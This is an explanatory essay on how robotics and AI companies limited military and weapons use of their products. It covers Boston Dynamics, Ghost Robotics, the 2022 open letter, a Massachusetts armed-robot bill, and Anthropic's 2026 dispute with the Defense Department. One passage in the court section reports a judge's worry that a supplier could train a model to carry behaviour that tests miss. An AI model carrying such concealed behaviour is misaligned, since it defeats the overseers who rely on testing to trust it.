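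Boston Dynamics easily found out about the gun. The artists wanted publicity and had approached the company about a project months earlier, Perry told Digital Trends. Someone with worse intentions would have kept quiet. The project also showed how little an owner needs to modify Spot to arm it. Customers can attach their own equipment and write their own software, which is much of the robot's appeal to civilian buyers but also makes it difficult to design a technical barrier against weapons.

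Two months later, photographs showed a Spot with French soldiers in a two-day exercise. According to The Verge's account, which techyes republished as *The French army is testing Boston Dynamics’ robot dog Spot*, military students captured a crossroads, defended a position and fought in a mock town. They ran each scenario once with people alone and once with several kinds of robot, including a tracked vehicle with an automatic cannon. The robots slowed the soldiers down but helped protect them. One student said he "died" in the urban battle without robots and survived when a robot scouted first. Spot ran out of battery during one exercise, and the soldiers had to carry it.

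Boston Dynamics had not known about the exercise, and a European distributor, Shark Robotics, had supplied the robot. Boston Dynamics later clarified to Futurism that it did know the French military was testing Spot. Perry said the company was "still evaluating" whether to forbid unarmed military uses of this kind. He considered it perfectly valid for an army to use robots to keep people out of danger, but wanted to know whether a robot at the front was helping to hurt someone.

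Scout robots are a hard case for a rule about weapons. A scout that finds a building empty protects the soldiers who enter it. If it finds an enemy inside, it may help them kill him, even though it carries no gun.

Boston Dynamics evidently decided against banning unarmed military use. Its ethical principles now include working with US governments and their allies, as long as they don't use the robots for weapons or targeting. The company has also slightly weakened its promise about weapons. In 2022, the Daily Dot quoted a promise to "not sell to nor partner with" anyone who wanted to use the robots as weapons. The company now promises not to "authorize" or partner with such people. The change may simply reflect that distributors make some of the sales, but a promise not to authorize a use is easier to keep than a promise not to sell to anyone planning it.

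### The customers in uniform

Military organizations have continued to use Spot. On October 5, 2022, NATO's communications agency announced that it was testing one, which it called a "remote-piloted 'dog'," for use in hazardous environments (NCI Agency, 2022). The next day, Boston Dynamics and five other companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. In a blog post about the letter, Boston Dynamics also committed to working with police departments and military agencies that protect the public.

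Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried Spot for bomb disposal. In Rozouvan's *MCL conducts trials with Boston Dynamics' robot Spot integrated with CBRNE sensors*, a British supplier puts the cost of a Spot with an arm at around £200,000 and lists a disrupter among the possible attachments. A disrupter breaks a bomb apart, usually by firing water or a projectile at it. It is meant to protect people but works much like a gun, so whether it violates Boston Dynamics' ban depends on what the operator aims it at.

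By November 2025, about 2,000 of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots were in use worldwide. Kelly reports that customers included the Dutch Ministry of Defense, Italy's national police, and more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada. Houston's police had three. A Boston Dynamics executive said that police interest had surged over the previous two years, although most customers were still industrial. If those 60 teams had two robots each, they would own about 6 percent of all Spots. Less is public about sales to police and armed forces in 2026, when the company's main announcements were about Atlas and car factories.

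### Why did the companies change?

iRobot's motive was mainly commercial. Its chief executive said so, and the company sold a business with modest revenue to concentrate on a larger one.

Boston Dynamics stopped depending on defense contracts because it had a new owner, Google, with plenty of money. Google decided against new military funding in 2013, and most of the defense money was gone by the end of 2015. The company's ban on armed use came too late to explain the change. It was written into Spot leases by 2019, when the company had little military income left to lose.

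Google may also have worried about recruitment. Many machine-learning researchers in the 2019 survey were willing to resign over autonomous weapons, which makes the motive plausible, but there is little direct evidence that recruitment influenced this decision.

The evidence for public fear is better. When Spot went on sale, Perry told the Associated Press that the "key goal" was to make sure people trusted robots. As an example, he said the company had turned down a customer who wanted a Spot for a haunted house, according to the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*. Visitors to a haunted house pay to be frightened, so the refusal protected the robot's image more than it protected them.

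Ethics may still have played a part, because the ban means giving up possible sales. Ghost Robotics, a rival, showed an armed robot dog at an Army conference in 2021 and said it would not tell government customers how to use its machines. Boston Dynamics has left that market to others despite losing money every year. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because Hyundai has been willing to cover the losses and wants robots that its factory workers will accept.

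## What do the pledges against armed robots promise, and have they held?

In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots, promised not to build "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Arms control campaigners believed it was the first company to do so, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots*. Ryan Gariepy, a co-founder and the chief technical officer, drafted the statement.

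Clearpath took its name from its original plan to build mine-clearing robots. The New Atlantis (2015) reported that Clearpath's clients included "various militaries worldwide" and major military contractors. Clearpath kept those clients, and its promise still allowed it to sell armies robots for clearing mines, carrying supplies or scouting. It could also have built an armed robot like SWORDS, which the U.S. Army sent to Iraq, because a soldier aimed and fired the robot's gun by radio.

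At a United Nations event in New York that October, Gariepy said that Clearpath would also refuse opportunities from others "which might encourage their developments" (Clearpath Robotics, 2014). Taken seriously, this pledge would rule out writing target-recognition software for another company's autonomous weapon.

Gariepy's reasons were partly technical. He saw a trade-off between how capable a robot is and how well people can predict and control it, and he worried that military needs would push autonomous weapons toward capability. He also wanted a rule that would bind Clearpath's competitors. In 2017 he was the first of 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence companies to sign a letter urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017).

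### A rifle on a robot dog

The next major pledge came after people began putting guns on walking robots. In October 2021, Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, displayed its four-legged Vision 60 with a rifle on its back at an Army trade show in Washington. Sword International had made the gun unit and advertised a range of 1,200 meters.

Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, defended the display in interviews. He said that Ghost did not make the weapon, that a person controlled it remotely, and that the company would not dictate how government customers used its robots. Ghost did restrict who could buy them, selling to the US and allied governments and refusing orders from Russia and China.

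This position is coherent for a defense supplier, since an elected government answers for its army in a way that a robot company does not. But the position makes Ghost's limits only as strict as its customers'. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so Ghost would have no reason under its policy to object if the Army later let software choose targets.

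Selling to armies has not hurt Ghost Robotics. In 2024 the U.S. Army tested the company's Vision 60 robot, fitted with a rifle turret, as a defense against drones. The same year, the South Korean arms maker LIG Nex1 completed its purchase of 60 percent of the company for about $240 million.

In July 2022 a video of a robot dog firing a submachine gun, apparently filmed in Russia, spread online. The robot looked like a cheap model from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The video probably did more than Ghost's rifle to prompt the pledge that followed, because the companies that made the pledge complained of "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots", and Ghost's display was a professional product for governments.

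### The 2022 letter, clause by clause

On October 6, 2022, six organizations published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". A summary by the law firm Mintz, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), lists them as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree.

The signatories promised not to weaponize their own "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics. Weaponizing means fitting a robot with a weapon or adapting the software to aim or fire one. A general-purpose robot is a mobile robot sold for many uses and not designed as a weapon, so a company could sign the letter and still design a separate machine as a weapon.

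The signatories also promised not to support others who weaponize their robots, but they did not define support. Helping a customer mount a gun clearly counts, but it is less clear whether selling spare parts to an army that has already mounted one does. A company can also support a weapon unknowingly, for example by sending a routine software update to every robot it has sold.

The third commitment is to review customers' intended uses carefully, but only "when possible". The fourth is to explore technical features that could reduce the risk, so a company could keep that promise by studying such features and deciding against them.

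The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. This exception covers bomb-disposal robots and armed drones, and it probably reassured the military and police customers that some signatories already had. The word "existing" is ambiguous because Ghost had shown its armed Vision 60 a year earlier, so a reader could count it as an existing technology or as the kind of machine the companies opposed.

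The letter and Clearpath's earlier statement draw the line in different places.

| Product | Clearpath statement, 2014 | Open letter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout robot for an army | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remote-controlled gun on a general-purpose robot | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Autonomous gun on a general-purpose robot | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Autonomous weapon designed as a weapon | Ruled out | Not covered |

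Clearpath was worried about machines that decide whom to kill. The six organizations were more worried that the public would lose trust in robots if people saw guns on the kind that companies hoped to sell to factories and homes. That concern is partly commercial, but the danger is still real. The six organizations set no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance, but they did ask lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

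### Contracts, customer checks and technical locks

Three of the signatories have very different contract terms. Boston Dynamics reserves the right to disable a Spot robot if its owner arms it. On its website, Unitree asks users not to make dangerous modifications. Open Robotics can do even less, because it gives its software away.

Open Robotics' best-known product is the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free set of software tools used in robots around the world. The organization admits in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that its licenses make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep ROS out of weapons. The US Army has supported its own military version of ROS. Open Robotics can withhold only its expertise and labor, and it has promised to do so.

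Customer checks work best for expensive robots that a company sells directly. A salesperson can reasonably spend a day investigating the buyer of a $74,500 robot. The same work could cost more than the profit on a $2,700 Unitree robot, and distributors and resellers make the final owner harder to identify. An army that wants a few cheap robots can also buy them through an ordinary company.

Technical locks would be more attractive if engineers could make them reliable. One idea is for the robot to detect gunfire and shut down. But a 4-gram rifle bullet leaving the barrel at 900 m/s has a momentum of 3.6 kg·m/s, so the recoil would change a 32 kg robot's velocity by about 0.11 m/s, or somewhat more once the escaping gas is included. Robots that balance dynamically routinely recover from harder shoves, so the software would have to tell a gunshot from a kick or a stumble. If it mistook a stumble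 on a staircase for a gunshot and shut the robot down, the robot could fall on someone.

Someone can also strap a gun with its own camera, trigger and radio to the robot, whose software would handle it like any other load. The software is not secure either. In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take control of several Unitree models. An owner with that level of access could probably remove a software lock.

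Companies can remove locks too. For years, the drone maker DJI used software to stop its drones from entering restricted airspace. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

### Public shame

Bad publicity deters companies more when they sell to the public. Boston Dynamics quickly condemned the artists who put a paintball gun on Spot because it wanted businesses and their workers to trust its robots. Ghost had much less to fear from such publicity, since its main customers were armed forces and a photograph of a rifle on a robot could serve as an advertisement.

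Shame also does nothing to stop people who arm a robot in secret.

### The Massachusetts bill

A law could apply to people who never signed a pledge or a contract. Two Massachusetts legislators, Lindsay Sabadosa and Michael Moore, filed a bill against armed robots in September 2023 (Wessling, 2023, *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*). Boston Dynamics, based in the state, supported it as a way to protect the public and "bring stability to an emerging market". The ACLU of Massachusetts, which had earlier criticized the state police over their use of Spot, also supported the bill.

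The bill failed in its first session. Its official record, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024), ends on December 31, 2024, with no further action. Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026) reports that the Senate had put a similar ban into a 2024 economic development package, but negotiators removed it from the final deal.

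Supporters tried again. Boston Dynamics sent a lawyer to testify in July 2025, according to The Robot Report. On May 20, 2026, the House passed a new version 155 to 1, as announced in Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026).

*An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, own or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. Drones count as robots. A first offender would have to serve at least 18 months, and a fourth offense would bring 10 to 15 years. Victims could also sue.

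The House bill sets strict limits on police. *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (Athol Daily News, 2026) reported that officers could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats. But in an emergency, the bill's text allows them only to destroy property. It would apparently forbid police from using a robot to kill a sniper, as Dallas police did in 2016. The clause on police training also seems to refer to the wrong paragraphs by mistake. Read literally, it lets officers train to destroy property but not to defuse bombs.

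Some civilian cases would be difficult. An art collective that wanted to repeat the paintball stunt could ask the attorney general for an entertainment waiver. An Ohio company sells a robot dog with a flamethrower and has promoted it for jobs such as clearing snow. The company could argue that its product is a tool, because the House defined a weapon as a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury".

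The bill would do little to restrict military robots. It exempts the Defense Department, the state's National Guard, and contractors working within the scope of a Defense Department contract. But a company that armed a robot at its own expense, hoping to sell it to the Army later, would still need a waiver. The exemptions resemble the one in the 2022 letter, and because of them a company with military customers can support the bill.

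On July 22, 2026, Boston Dynamics demonstrated its technology at the State House, where the sponsors were again calling for the bill to pass, according to MassRobotics' *Robotics companies showcase innovation at the Massachusetts Statehouse* (2026). The Senate added its own ban to another economic development package instead of voting on the House bill, and passed that package the next day. The two versions differ, judging by the summary in the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026).

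| | House bill | Senate amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Prison for a first offense | 18 months to 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Defense contractors | Exempt within a Defense Department contract, otherwise need a waiver | Waiver process |
| Police use of armed robots | Bombs, and destroying property when lives are in danger | Bombs, with a warrant |

The Senate's package also included $100 million to help the defense sector grow. The senators evidently saw no conflict between banning armed robots in civilian hands and attracting companies that might build them for the military.

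The ban had most likely not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to a Senate committee on May 21. State Senator Jo Comerford wrote that a conference committee would negotiate a single version of the economic package. Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations* that on November 17 the legislature had 13 bills outstanding and the House majority leader did not expect it to finish them all. Neither chamber held a recorded vote the following week, according to Katzen's *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (2026). Recent announcements in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Press Room* include a deal on highway safety but none on economic development.

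Any bill that does not reach the governor by January 5, 2027, will expire. The ban is again a minor part of a large package, which is how it was lost in 2024.

California's legislature unanimously approved a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Mintz reports that Newsom thought it would restrict useful police work too much.

### The signatories' records

Five of the six signatories appear to have kept their main promise. Since the letter, there has been no well-documented case of Agility, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath or Open Robotics arming a robot or helping someone else do so. This is only moderately strong evidence, because armies do not announce everything they attach to a robot.

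The pledge was easy for some of the companies that signed it to keep. Agility makes a two-legged robot that moves containers in warehouses, and ANYbotics sells inspection robots to industrial sites. Neither is known to have given up a weapons business. Boston Dynamics had more opportunities to break the pledge because it sells to bomb squads, police and armed forces. It has also done the most to turn the pledge into enforceable rules, through its sales terms and its work on the Massachusetts bill.

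Clearpath and Open Robotics raise a different problem, because the signatories did not say whether a pledge still applies after a sale. An Alphabet company bought Open Robotics' commercial arm in December 2022, two months after the letter, and Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. Rockwell has little reason to arm Clearpath's robots, but a less scrupulous buyer could keep a company's engineers without honoring its pledge.

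### Unitree and the Chinese army

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed robot dogs in Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. A small one weighing about 15 kg scouted ahead, while a larger one weighing about 50 kg carried an automatic rifle. A soldier described the armed robot as a new member of the team for fighting in cities.

Both robots were probably made by Unitree. The smaller one looked like the company's Go2 and the larger one like its B1, and their weights match those models. The heavier "robot wolves" shown at an air show in November 2024, and later in a Beijing military parade, came from a state-owned arms group. Unitree isn't responsible for them, although videos of them often circulate alongside videos of the first two.

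Unitree has denied selling its products to the Chinese military. The denial may be true, since the army could have bought the robots from a distributor or through another company. In that case, Unitree kept its promise not to support weaponization and failed only in reviewing customers, which it had promised to do "when possible". If it sold the robots knowing how the army would use them, it broke the pledge outright. The public evidence does not show which happened.

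Unitree also has less freedom than the other signatories to object afterward. Boston Dynamics could criticize an art collective at no risk, but a Chinese company that publicly criticized China's army, or switched off the army's robots, could endanger its business.

This has also happened outside China. In 2023 US Marines in California tested a rocket launcher on a small robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. The robot in the Russian video was probably a Unitree too. The company's machines are popular for these experiments because they are cheap and easy to modify, which is also why students like them.

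American officials have responded mainly to Unitree being a Chinese company. In May 2025, members of a House committee on China asked the administration to investigate the company and consider restrictions. They cited the robots' use in Chinese military exercises and a hidden remote-access feature that researchers had found in the Go1. That September, the Commerce Department opened a national security investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery, which could lead to tariffs. Neither step by itself barred Americans from buying Unitree robots.

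These measures would not make armed robots less common. The Army was testing its own rifle-carrying robot dog a year before the House members wrote their letter. An American ban on Unitree might keep Chinese software out of police stations and laboratories, but the Chinese army could still buy the robots at home.

### Foundation's argument for armed humanoids

Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, rejects the idea behind the pledges. It makes a humanoid robot, Phantom, for factories and armies, and wants it to carry weapons. The company has $24 million in research funding from the Defense Department and sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. This work doesn't violate the 2022 letter because Foundation never signed it.

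The company argues that China and Russia will build robot soldiers whatever American companies decide, so holding back would only leave the United States behind. It also argues that losing a robot is better than losing a soldier. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder and former Marine, has called sending robots instead of people a moral imperative.

The exercises in China support the first argument as far as robot dogs are concerned, because a pledge by six organizations did not stop a major army from putting a rifle on one. But the argument is about what governments need, and the 2022 letter leaves them free to buy from companies that specialize in weapons. If Boston Dynamics keeps its pledge, for example, the U.S. Army can still buy from Ghost Robotics. So it doesn't follow that every maker of warehouse robots should also sell to the infantry.

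The second argument is strong for soldiers on the side with the robots, but it applies to any remote-controlled machine. Ukraine already uses wheeled and tracked robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and sometimes fire machine guns. Foundation therefore needs to show that a humanoid would save soldiers these simpler machines could not. The most plausible cases are inside buildings, where a humanoid might climb stairs, open doors and use equipment designed for people.

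Comparing a robot with a soldier also leaves out the risk that leaders will attack more readily if their own troops are not in danger, even though the people in the building could still be shot.

Many roboticists would raise practical objections first, because humanoids are still unreliable. They usually run for only a few hours on a charge and can fall when they lose their footing or their software fails. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, advised people in 2025 to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot, even an unarmed one. An armed humanoid that loses power may topple with its rifle pointing at the soldiers beside it.

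This objection could weaken quickly, since walking robots have improved greatly since so many fell at DARPA's 2015 competition. Armies also accept unreliable equipment when it is cheap enough to lose. Ukraine loses many drones but keeps using them because they do enough damage to justify their cost. A Phantom that worked half the time might be useful for carrying ammunition across open ground, but it would be far too unreliable to distinguish fighters from civilians in a dark room.

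Foundation has shown that it can get Defense Department money for its research and get robots into a war zone for testing. Its claims about combat are still forecasts. In July 2026 it said humanoids might become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war* (2026). The company has also talked of building 50,000 robots by the end of 2027.

The trials in Ukraine test Phantom better than a laboratory demonstration would, but two robots are too few to show how often it would fail in regular use. The research money also doesn't commit the military to buying Phantom. DARPA paid to develop LS3, the robot mule, but the Marines didn't want it.

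## What happened when AI companies limited military use?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic grew mostly on private money. The Defense Department came to them as a customer, whereas it had been an early funder of many robotics laboratories. All three companies have at some point limited military use of their technology. Google and OpenAI loosened their limits without being forced to, even though a company that can survive without defense contracts should find such limits easier to keep than a laboratory that depends on DARPA. Anthropic kept two limits and lost its military customer over them.

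### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone video, and Google agreed to help. After employees learned of the contract in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a petition against it and around a dozen resigned, according to The New School's *Media Studies’ Peter Asaro Urges Google to Withdraw from Controversial Pentagon Contract*. The signers made up roughly one in twenty employees of Google's parent company. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani wrote a letter supporting the employees, which some 800 academics signed. They wanted Google to end the contract, develop no military technology and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

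Google met some of these demands. In June 2018 it said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. These ruled out weapons and other technologies mainly intended "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", along with surveillance that violated international norms. Google could still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles did not clearly rule out another project like Maven, because software that labels trucks in a video is useful to analysts whether or not an attack follows.

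Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and the resulting Maven Smart System later used Anthropic's model, Claude.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of forbidden uses of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer named any kind of weapon it would refuse to build. That December, the Defense Department launched an internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model.

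Google's promise depended on its own managers and staff, since nobody outside the company could enforce it. Google probably dropped it because competition in AI had increased and the staff had less influence than in 2018. Financial need can't explain the decision, because the company was rich throughout, as it had been in 2013, when it bought Boston Dynamics and decided against new military funding.

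### OpenAI's lawful purposes

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then removed those words, which allowed some military work, but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

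In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Department of War's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces part of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The company also announced three "red lines", saying the military could not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

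The contract's clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. According to SQ Magazine, it forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where law or policy requires human control. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so some autonomous weapons might comply with both the directive and the contract. The department can also rewrite the directive. The Decoder concluded that the phrase about lawful use left plenty of room for interpretation.

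OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more. The company provides its models only through the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field, and runs software that looks for forbidden uses. A weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio can't rely on a distant data center. But a cloud model could still choose targets for a weapon with a good connection, so keeping models in the cloud prevents only some kinds of autonomous weapon.

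SUN MEDIA reports a further condition, that OpenAI's technology will not go into systems that use force without proper human authorization and defined operating limits. A commander could presumably meet that condition by authorizing a whole mission in advance.

### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare".

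These terms allowed Claude a large role in combat. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that Claude helped the military sort satellite images and drone footage and identify potential targets, and that sources told the BBC its uses included operations against Iran.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a general policy.

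On February 24 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the military.

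Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally applied the label in early March under two procurement laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

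Some of Anthropic's competitors took its side. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from OpenAI and Google employees and from retired senior military officers.

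### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Unlike technology executives, elected officials and their appointees answer to voters for how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

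Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. He gave the example of a commander under missile attack, who could not wait for that call.

This is a good argument against letting a supplier intervene in a particular operation, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belonged to the department. But a limit that both sides know about before the sale doesn't give the supplier that power. A buyer who dislikes the limit can choose another product, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Requiring that uses be "lawful" also gives elected legislators less control than it suggests. Congress has passed no detailed law on autonomous weapons, so much of the relevant policy is a directive that the department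 wrote for itself.

Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that some uses of AI were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". SUN MEDIA reported that Ryan Gariepy, who drafted Clearpath's 2014 pledge against autonomous weapons, also said AI was not ready for life-and-death decisions because it often fails in unexpected ways. This objection, like the computer scientists' case against the Star Wars missile defense program in the 1980s, will weaken if engineers make the technology reliable.

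The company's objection to mass surveillance would still apply if the technology improved, because a more accurate system would make such surveillance worse. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, software might combine legally obtained records on millions of people into detailed profiles, which no agency has enough staff to do by hand.

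Anthropic also appealed to conscience, saying that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Few people on either side disputed that a company may refuse a contract for that reason. The lawsuits were about what the government could do to Anthropic after it refused.

### Two courts disagree

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the department could choose any supplier, but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She found that the company could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Officials had also kept negotiating, and the day after Hegseth signed the formal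 designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, in a 2–1 decision about the other procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

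Lin's findings are strongest for models the military already had, while Katsas was also concerned about how Anthropic might design Claude. His concern is technically plausible because training can give a model behavior that tests miss. But it applies to every supplier, including OpenAI, which kept more control over its models than Anthropic did.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
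|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control |
| Company's view of military use | None | Its own monitoring software |
| Company's control after delivery | None | Runs and updates the safeguards |

If the department's main fear had been interference, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. Officials may have trusted OpenAI because it had accepted their terms, but then the label looks more like a response to Anthropic's refusal than to a weakness in Claude.

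The label also covers less than Hegseth announced. Government lawyers said that, under the law at issue in California, contractors could still use Claude for other customers. They could also use it under an ordinary license to write software for a military system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But customers had to react before anyone explained this. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

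On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing.

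By then the department had stopped using Claude. In September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. The BBC reported the end of Claude's use in early October, about a month after the original deadline, in a story republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

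### What the public accepts

A few weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results. Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

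The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Every other use scored above the midpoint in every country. Only about 5 percent of the variation in overall support was between countries, so support varied much more within countries than between them.

The researchers also measured which attitudes went with support for the six uses combined.

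| Attitude | Change in support for each one-point rise |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI poses risks to society | +0.10 |
| International rules and institutions work | +0.10 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 |
| Machines should never decide to kill | −0.01 |

Moral opposition to machines that kill had almost no connection with people's views of military AI in general, but its connection with their views of the fully autonomous system was about eight times as strong. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses. They may think it is dangerous to leave such a powerful technology to rivals, but the survey can't confirm this.

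People therefore felt most uneasy about one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, but most national averages still leaned toward accepting it. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 were much more hostile to autonomous weapons. However, the 2026 question described a defensive system, and respondents would probably have been less accepting of an attacking drone. The military questions did not cover who should set the limits, so neither Hegseth nor Amodei can claim public support on that point.

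### What can a buyer do that a research funder can't?

When Benjamin Kuipers refused military money, the agencies he turned down could not control who else funded him. A DARPA program manager can end a team's contract, but the team can take its ideas to another funder.

The Defense Department had more power over Anthropic because it was buying a product that other companies also used. It could tell its contractors to stop using Claude, which threatened Anthropic's revenue from private customers. It could demand the same terms from every AI company and give the work to those that accepted, or threaten to compel Anthropic to sell. When a supplier agrees to follow department policy, as OpenAI did on autonomous weapons, officials can loosen the limit by rewriting the policy, without renegotiating the contract.

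Some of these powers belong only to governments. A hospital that disliked Anthropic's terms could buy from someone else, but it could not declare the company a threat to national security. The courts may still take that power away from the department in cases like this one.

Robot makers could face similar pressure. The organizations that signed the 2022 letter against arming general-purpose robots also limit how customers can use their products, and robots increasingly depend on AI software. If the department treated that software as an AI service, its demand for "any lawful use" would conflict with Boston Dynamics' ban on weapons.

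Private money did help Anthropic refuse, because the company could give up a $200 million agreement and stay in business. The dispute also attracted customers. Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic's limits applied only to its own models, so they stopped restricting the department once it moved its work to other companies.
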